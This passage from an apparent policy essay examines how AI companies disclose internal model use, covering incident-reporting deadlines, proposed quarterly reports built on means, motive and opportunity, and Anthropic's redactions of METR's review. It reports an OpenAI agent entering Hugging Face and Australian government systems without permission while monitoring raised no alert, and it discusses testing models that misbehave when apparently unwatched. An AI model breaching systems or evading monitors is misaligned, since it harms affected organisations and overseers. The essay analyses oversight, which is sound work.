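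Companies also have a lot of room to interpret their duties. Both laws call for a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A company might reasonably think that 50 engineers trying a model for two weeks is not extensive use, even if the model can change the company's code during that time. The laws also do not specify how much a model has to change between reports before the company must update its disclosures.

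It is not entirely clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper think this probably includes internal ones. But the detailed report on a model is due only when the company places the model on the market. If OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra, the EU's AI Office might never receive that report, though it could still learn about the model from an incident report.

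The incident deadlines would have made some difference in Australia if they had applied. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But New York's law was not yet in force, and California's covers only a narrow class of incidents, which did not include the Hugging Face break-in. The report would also have gone to US officials, and Australians would have had to rely on them to pass it on to the Australian government.

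### What a report should contain

The laws leave the contents of the quarterly reports largely to the companies. Two papers from 2026 try to fill the gap. Delaney and colleagues want each report to argue that it is safe for the company to use its riskiest internal model, considering both a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses it. They borrow the questions a detective might ask about a suspect:

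- **Means:** could the model or employee do serious harm without anyone noticing? Evidence might include the share of programming tasks the model can complete in the company's own code.
- **Motive:** is there any sign that they would? A company can give a model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave and see what it does. It should also report minor incidents, since these may be early warnings.
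- **Opportunity:** what could they reach, and who is watching? This covers permissions, monitoring, and tests of whether the monitoring works.

In 2024 a company could argue that its model was too weak to do much harm, but that argument stops holding as models improve. The argument that a model has little opportunity to do harm holds for longer if the company keeps testing its controls. The June breach shows why that testing matters, because the agent had both the ability and a way out, and OpenAI's monitoring did not alert anyone.

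Charnock and colleagues ask about capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules. They recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they pick out four questions that are useful and fairly easy to answer: what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it will respond; how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones; what safeguards apply to the internal models; and what share of changes to the process for training new models a human expert reviews. A legislator could learn a good deal from the last answer about how far people still control AI research, and a company could give it with one number and a sentence on its methods.

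The question about safeguards is the riskiest to answer in public, because a detailed answer would help someone get around them. Both papers therefore suggest two versions of the report, a general one for the public and a fuller one for regulators. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about disloyal employees in a confidential annex. They also want companies to consider that a misbehaving model might read the public version.

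The papers combine regular reports with updates prompted by specific events. Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. Delaney and colleagues would give a company 14 days to update its report after something undermines its safety argument, such as a much more capable model or a serious incident. Quarterly reports would catch small changes that add up. If little had changed, the company could mostly repeat its last report.

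This would shorten the gap in the earlier example from three months to two weeks. As Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, it would also bring back some of the rush that a fixed schedule avoids. The company would also decide for itself whether a change was significant. Two weeks seems a reasonable compromise for a report to a regulator, but it is probably too short for a public version, which lawyers and press officers will want to read.

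Neither paper estimates what this would cost. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models, and less once it can reuse test results. The more serious drawbacks concern competition and reputation. A public report might reveal a training run long before release, or show that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, which could push rivals to do the same. A company may also stop looking for problems if it has to publish embarrassing findings.

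### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic has published reports on its internal models and let an outside group check them. The results show how much competition can limit disclosure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

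METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

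Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence is better than the usual commercial one. If the evidence showed rivals how to speed up their own research, publishing it could make the whole industry move faster and leave everyone less time to prepare. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell which motive explains a particular cut. METR notes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Outside economists might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it.

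This matters more to a legislator deciding whether to slow the industry down than to a programmer wondering whether to retrain. The programmer mainly needs the estimate that progress has doubled, which METR published. The legislator needs to know how reliable that estimate is, and has to take METR's word for it.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Publishing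 that phrase seems unlikely to have helped a competitor.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public would not have learned of this disagreement if METR had not seen the private version of the report.

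Outside checks are also slow. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) published its review on 8 May and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. By then Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview for ten weeks. METR's review of the August report came out on 5 November, again more than two months after the report. With quarterly reporting, a review this slow appears shortly before the next report is due, or after it.

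### Is telling a regulator enough?

Confidential reports avoid most of these drawbacks because regulators can read them without rivals seeing them. Kwon and Casper point to industries where officials learn about risks early. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their plans for a trial before it begins. But the people at risk in those industries usually have some notice too, whereas nobody asked Hugging Face's users whether OpenAI should test its agents. Patients consent to a trial, and people who live near a nuclear plant can often comment before the authorities approve it.

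A regulator can hold a company to account on the public's behalf if it has the staff, legal powers and information to do so. A Californian official who reads only the required summary may know much less than METR did. Even a well-informed regulator does not help anyone prepare unless it shares some of what it knows. A hospital's security manager cannot protect her network against agents she has not heard of, and she has no say in whether a company lets them use the live internet.

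Telling a regulator does not count as telling the people affected, though it may be the right first step when the details are dangerous. An organisation whose computers an agent has entered should hear about it directly, even if the regulator already knows. In the Medicare case, Services Australia needed the technical details at once, while patients could reasonably wait a few days to be told, until the agency had secured the portal.

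For everyone else, companies could publish a shortened version of the quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues point out that this would be little extra work, because companies in California already have to write the confidential one. The public version might disclose that the company is using an unreleased model that is much better at hacking than its public ones, whether its agents can reach the live internet, and how often in the past three months they entered a system without permission. Competitors would learn very little from this, but it might have given Services Australia enough information to decide to give AI companies a contact address where someone reads messages the day they arrive.
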